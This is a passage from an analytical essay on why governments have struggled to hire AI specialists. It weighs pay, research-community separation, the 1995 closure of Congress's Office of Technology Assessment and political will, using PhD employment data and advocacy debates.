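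Each of these causes would have different effects. If the main cause was the separation between technical safety and governance research, governments should have a greater shortage of AI specialists than of comparable specialists in other fields, and the shortage should ease as the two communities mix. If it was pay, few people should be entering government from any field in which companies hire heavily. If it was Congress losing its technical advisers in 1995, Congress should have lacked advice on every technical subject since then. If it was a lack of political will, a government that decided it wanted experts should have been able to find them fairly quickly.

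### How many AI graduates enter government

Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that less than 1 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in the United States went into government. They cited the 2017 edition of an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. In it, Zweben and Bizot (2018) counted 203 new AI PhD graduates whose first jobs their departments could identify. Two of them had gone to work for a government, so one more would have raised the share to 1.5 per cent.

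Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same survey to track AI doctorates from 2010 to 2024. The table below includes only graduates who took jobs in companies, universities or government. The government figures are the total minus the other two groups.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 1.1% |
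| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 2.0% |

The figure that Reuel and colleagues used was therefore old, but it was still about right in 2022. The share has since risen to 2 per cent, though with numbers this small, some of the rise may be due to chance. If AI graduates had been equally likely to enter government in 2021 and 2024, a difference at least this large would have appeared about 13 per cent of the time.

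The earlier fall is too large to dismiss in this way. Between 2014 and 2021, the number of AI doctoral graduates joining companies more than doubled, while the number joining government fell from eight to two. Technical safety and governance research also grew up as separate fields in those years, so the timing does not rule out the separation as a cause. But most of these graduates belonged to neither field, and it is hard to see how a division between two small groups would have affected where they chose to work.

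These figures cover only first jobs, and many of the British institute's early recruits had already worked at companies or research groups. Counting only the new graduates a government hires can therefore understate how many AI specialists it has.

### What pay explains

Companies want people with AI doctorates because their training can lead directly to products and revenue. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70 per cent of new graduates with AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023, a far higher share than two decades earlier. Reuel and colleagues mention lower public-sector salaries as a drawback of AI governance work, and add that academics who take it on may wait longer for tenure.

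Some of the British institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions to join it. A government cannot close a gap that large by adding a few grades to its pay scale. It has to recruit from the limited number of people who will accept much less money for a few years.

However, pay has had less effect since 2022 than one might expect. The share of new AI doctoral graduates who joined companies fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, even though companies' salary offers reached new highs. The number of graduates grew by 22 per cent over the same period, and nearly all of the additional graduates went to universities, which also pay less than companies. Evidently, many AI specialists will turn down the highest salary for work they prefer if someone offers them a suitable post.

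Most federal jobs are open only to citizens, which also limits how many AI graduates the government can hire. Stanford HAI found that 55 per cent of the people who earned American doctorates in AI software subjects in 2024 were not US residents. If none of these non-residents could apply, the 2 per cent who entered government would be more than 4 per cent of those who could. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, but it suggests that eligible graduates are less reluctant to work for the government than the usual figure implies.

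### Other technical fields

The broadest comparison comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. It covers people with new American doctorates who had a definite job in the United States other than a postdoctoral post.

| Field | To companies, 2024 | To government, 1994 | To government, 2024 |
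|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 65.4% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 49.5% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Physical sciences | 70.7% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Engineering | 74.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 51.9% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| Geosciences | 37.3% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| All science and engineering | 52.4% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

In 2024, computing had the lowest share of new doctorates entering government of any science or engineering field, and its share was already well below average in 1994. Most of the fall had happened by 2009, when the share was 3.8 per cent. The technical AI safety and governance research communities barely existed then, so separating them could not have caused the early fall. The percentages imply that about 26 new computing doctorates entered government in 1994 and about 34 in 2024, so government hiring stayed roughly level while the field more than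 tripled in size.

The explanation based on pay fits engineering poorly. Companies hire a larger share of new engineers than of new computer scientists, yet engineers are almost three times as likely to enter government. Citizenship does not explain the difference either, because non-residents earn about the same share of doctorates in AI hardware subjects, which include several branches of engineering, as in AI software. A more likely reason is that governments have long employed many engineers and have jobs ready for them. The same is true of geoscientists, whom agencies need for weather forecasting and geological surveys.

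Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because its specialists also study computing and can earn a lot in companies. In Zweben and Bizot's survey, 7 of 111 new security specialists (6.3 per cent) entered government, compared with 1 per cent of AI specialists. If the two groups had been equally likely to enter government, a gap this large in favour of security would have appeared only about 1 per cent of the time. Companies hired just over half of the security specialists and about 60 per cent of the AI specialists, so the private market was strong for both.

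This is the best evidence in the employment data that AI had a shortage of its own. It is consistent with the separation, but also with the simpler explanation that in 2017 intelligence and defence agencies had been hiring security specialists for decades, while no government had a team for testing advanced AI models. Even with those established jobs, security staffing remained a worry. The Partnership for Public Service's *Cyber IN-Security* (2009) was about strengthening the federal cybersecurity workforce, years before the same concern arose over AI.

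The share of new AI PhDs entering government has since moved closer to the share for the rest of computing. The Computing Research Association's survey found that 44 of 1,515 new American computing PhDs with known jobs entered government in 2025, or 2.9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the latest figure for AI. Most of what looks like a shortage of AI specialists is therefore a shortage of computer scientists in general. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) drew on briefings about hiring shortfalls in government, industry and universities, but concluded that the data needed to measure the gap between supply and demand do not exist.

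### The advisory office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it early notice of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Over 23 years its staff of about 200 produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. Their subjects included genetic engineering, climate change and defence against nuclear weapons.

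The Republican majority elected in 1994 closed the office at the end of September 1995 to save money. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) put the office's annual budget at $22 million. That is well over $40 million in today's money, more than four times what Congress appropriated for the American AI testing centre in 2026. Not all Republicans welcomed the closure. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a Republican congressman's tribute in the Congressional Record, praised the staff for giving Congress objective and thorough analysis of critical technical issues.

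No single body replaced the office. Congress relied on its research service, the National Academies and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and later built its own technology assessment team. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) describes a plan to increase that team from 49 analysts to 140. Even with 140 analysts, the team would have been smaller than the office that closed, and it would have had to cover all of science and technology.

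In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it again needed a separate advisory body. The National Academy of Public Administration, which carried out the study, advised against reviving the old office. It preferred to strengthen the existing teams at GAO and the research service, and to create an office of scientifically trained staff to advise the committees that deal with science. It argued that Congress needed more "absorptive capacity", meaning people inside the institution who can understand technical advice and use it. Reuel and colleagues make a similar case for technical staff in governing bodies.

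That study concerned what Congress needed next, not how much harm the closure had done. The harm is hard to measure because nobody knows which laws would have been better with the office's advice. A staff of 200 with a record of studying new technologies would probably have examined language models before most members of Congress had heard of them. But the office worked for Congress, so its closure cannot explain shortages in the Commerce Department or the White House. Nor can it explain why Britain's DSIT, which had lost no such office, had only one frontier AI researcher in early 2023.

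### Fellowships

Fellowships can partly make up for both low pay and missing posts. An outside organisation selects people with technical knowledge, supports them for a limited time and places them in a congressional office or an agency. Reuel and colleagues recommend two American programmes, TechCongress and Horizon, to researchers who want to move into policy. The host gets an adviser it might not have been able to afford, and the adviser can try government work without permanently giving up another career.

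The main criticism is about who funds the fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to leading AI companies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and toward catastrophic risks.

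This concern applies even to competent, honest fellows, because a funder influences the advice a legislature hears by choosing which specialists to support. The obvious remedy is for Congress to pay for its own advisers, as it did until 1995. The criticism also complicates the argument that separating technical safety from governance research left policymakers short of expertise. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both fields, so the fellowships were one place where the two communities worked together, and that closeness was part of what the critics disliked.

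Training programmes can have a similar effect. Segerie of CeSIA also founded a series of short courses in AI safety. By his count, about 150 of some 400 former students now work at places such as the EU AI Office, the British institute and MATS, a research training programme. The figure includes both public and private bodies, but it suggests that people can sometimes move into government without a long career change.

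### The argument about political will

Segerie himself thinks a lack of expertise is the smaller problem. In mid-2026 he argued that a lack of political will, rather than a lack of research, was holding AI governance back. He told readers to discount his view because he runs an organisation that does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

He starts from the claim that companies and governments already know of many useful safety measures that they do not adopt. He cites ratings by SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent, while a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. He also cites the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which the American government's AI Action Plan mentioned but no law yet requires.

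The ratings only partly support him. Closing the gap between 35 and 59 per cent would take no new research, since at least one company already follows each of the practices involved. But the remaining 41 points are for practices that no company follows. Some may be expensive or inconvenient, and others may be impossible until researchers develop better methods.

Segerie argues that few policymakers have heard the main risks explained. He roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums have never had a proper conversation about them. He also cites a count of 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of human control, up from a handful in early 2023. He estimates that only about three of them understand the issue well enough to start acting on it.

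Segerie's team also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned risks to human survival. A reader pointed out that about 7 per cent mentioned loss of control in some form, and Segerie added that figure to his account. The higher figure matters because an official can take uncontrollable AI seriously without using the word "extinction".

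Experts themselves sometimes keep quiet about risks. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten organisations that did not name any specific risk, although most of them had supported an appeal for international limits on AI. The organisations hoped that a cautious document would get them a hearing. CeSIA declined to sign it, but had removed the page about risks from its own website to look more respectable, which Segerie now regards as a mistake. Officials can therefore lack advice even when they are in regular contact with people who could give it.

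The last part of the argument is that the field puts too little effort into persuasion. Segerie reports that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. The ratio comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in 2025. Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had trouble raising money, so he too had an interest in the result. The ratio also does not show that more advocates would succeed. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes only slightly. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves, but one could also conclude that persuasion takes a lot of work for a small result.

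Dean Ball, the policy writer who criticised strict compute thresholds, reported after a summit in Delhi that many policymakers had heard about very powerful AI and chosen to dismiss it, partly because they saw it as an American preoccupation. If so, explaining the risks again would not help much. Segerie replies that such officials distrust the people warning them, and that the remedy is advocates with no ties to American companies.

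### Whether the tools can wait

Another objection is that political will can form quickly, while tools for verifying limits on AI development take years to build. A crisis might persuade governments within months to adopt limits that nobody can yet verify. On this view, researchers should build the tools now, before the political will exists.

Segerie answers that political will probably won't rise fast enough by itself, and that a crisis leads to good policy only if officials already understand what it means. He also thinks basic verification methods are good enough to start with. Some are, since a government could place evaluators inside domestic companies or start counting chips without any new invention. But the methods for verifying an agreement between the United States and China weren't ready in 2026, when engineers were still testing network equipment for it on a few racks.

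Segerie's account of Mythos also supports the other side. He concedes that Anthropic's model, and the company's later meeting at the White House, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all the campaigning organisations together. He adds that most policymakers he met remained suspicious and did not consider other dangers. Still, the episode suggests that politicians can become interested suddenly, as they did with the 1987 missile treaty. Inspection methods were useful then because engineers had prepared them in advance.

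The shortages of technical expertise and political will are also harder to separate than Segerie's argument implies. He complains that some people in charge of AI in government do not know what a jailbreak is, but that is a gap in technical knowledge that any competent adviser could fill in a few minutes. Part of what looks like a lack of will may arise because no one in the office can explain why the subject matters.

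### Which explanation fits best

The British institute is the closest thing to an experiment on staffing. The government never matched company salaries, and the research communities had changed little in the months before hiring began. But a prime minister now wanted a team, and he had one within a year. The American centre also had skilled staff, but the White House limited what they could publish. In both countries, the government's wishes affected its supply of usable advice more than the organisation of research did.

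The rise in AI PhD graduates entering government after 2022 is harder to interpret. It happened as technical safety and governance researchers began to work together more closely, as the separation explanation predicts. But governments were also opening testing bodies and advertising jobs at the time, so the graduates may have joined because jobs were available.

Congress helps to distinguish the two explanations because it created few technical posts of its own. Technical safety and governance researchers have mixed for more than three years, and several have advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic. Yet in June 2026 a senator still had to ask the White House to let the government's own testers publish their findings. Better contact among researchers could not give Congress an advisory office it had chosen to do without.

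Pay and the loss of advisory bodies have much less to do with the missing tools. A researcher who joins a company for the salary can still develop tests there, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed technology rather than building it. Political will matters more because governments can fund research, but the people who first tested models for dangerous capabilities did so without a government asking them to. Work on thresholds, risk models and verification came late, and the main explanation other than the separation is still the small number of people in the field.
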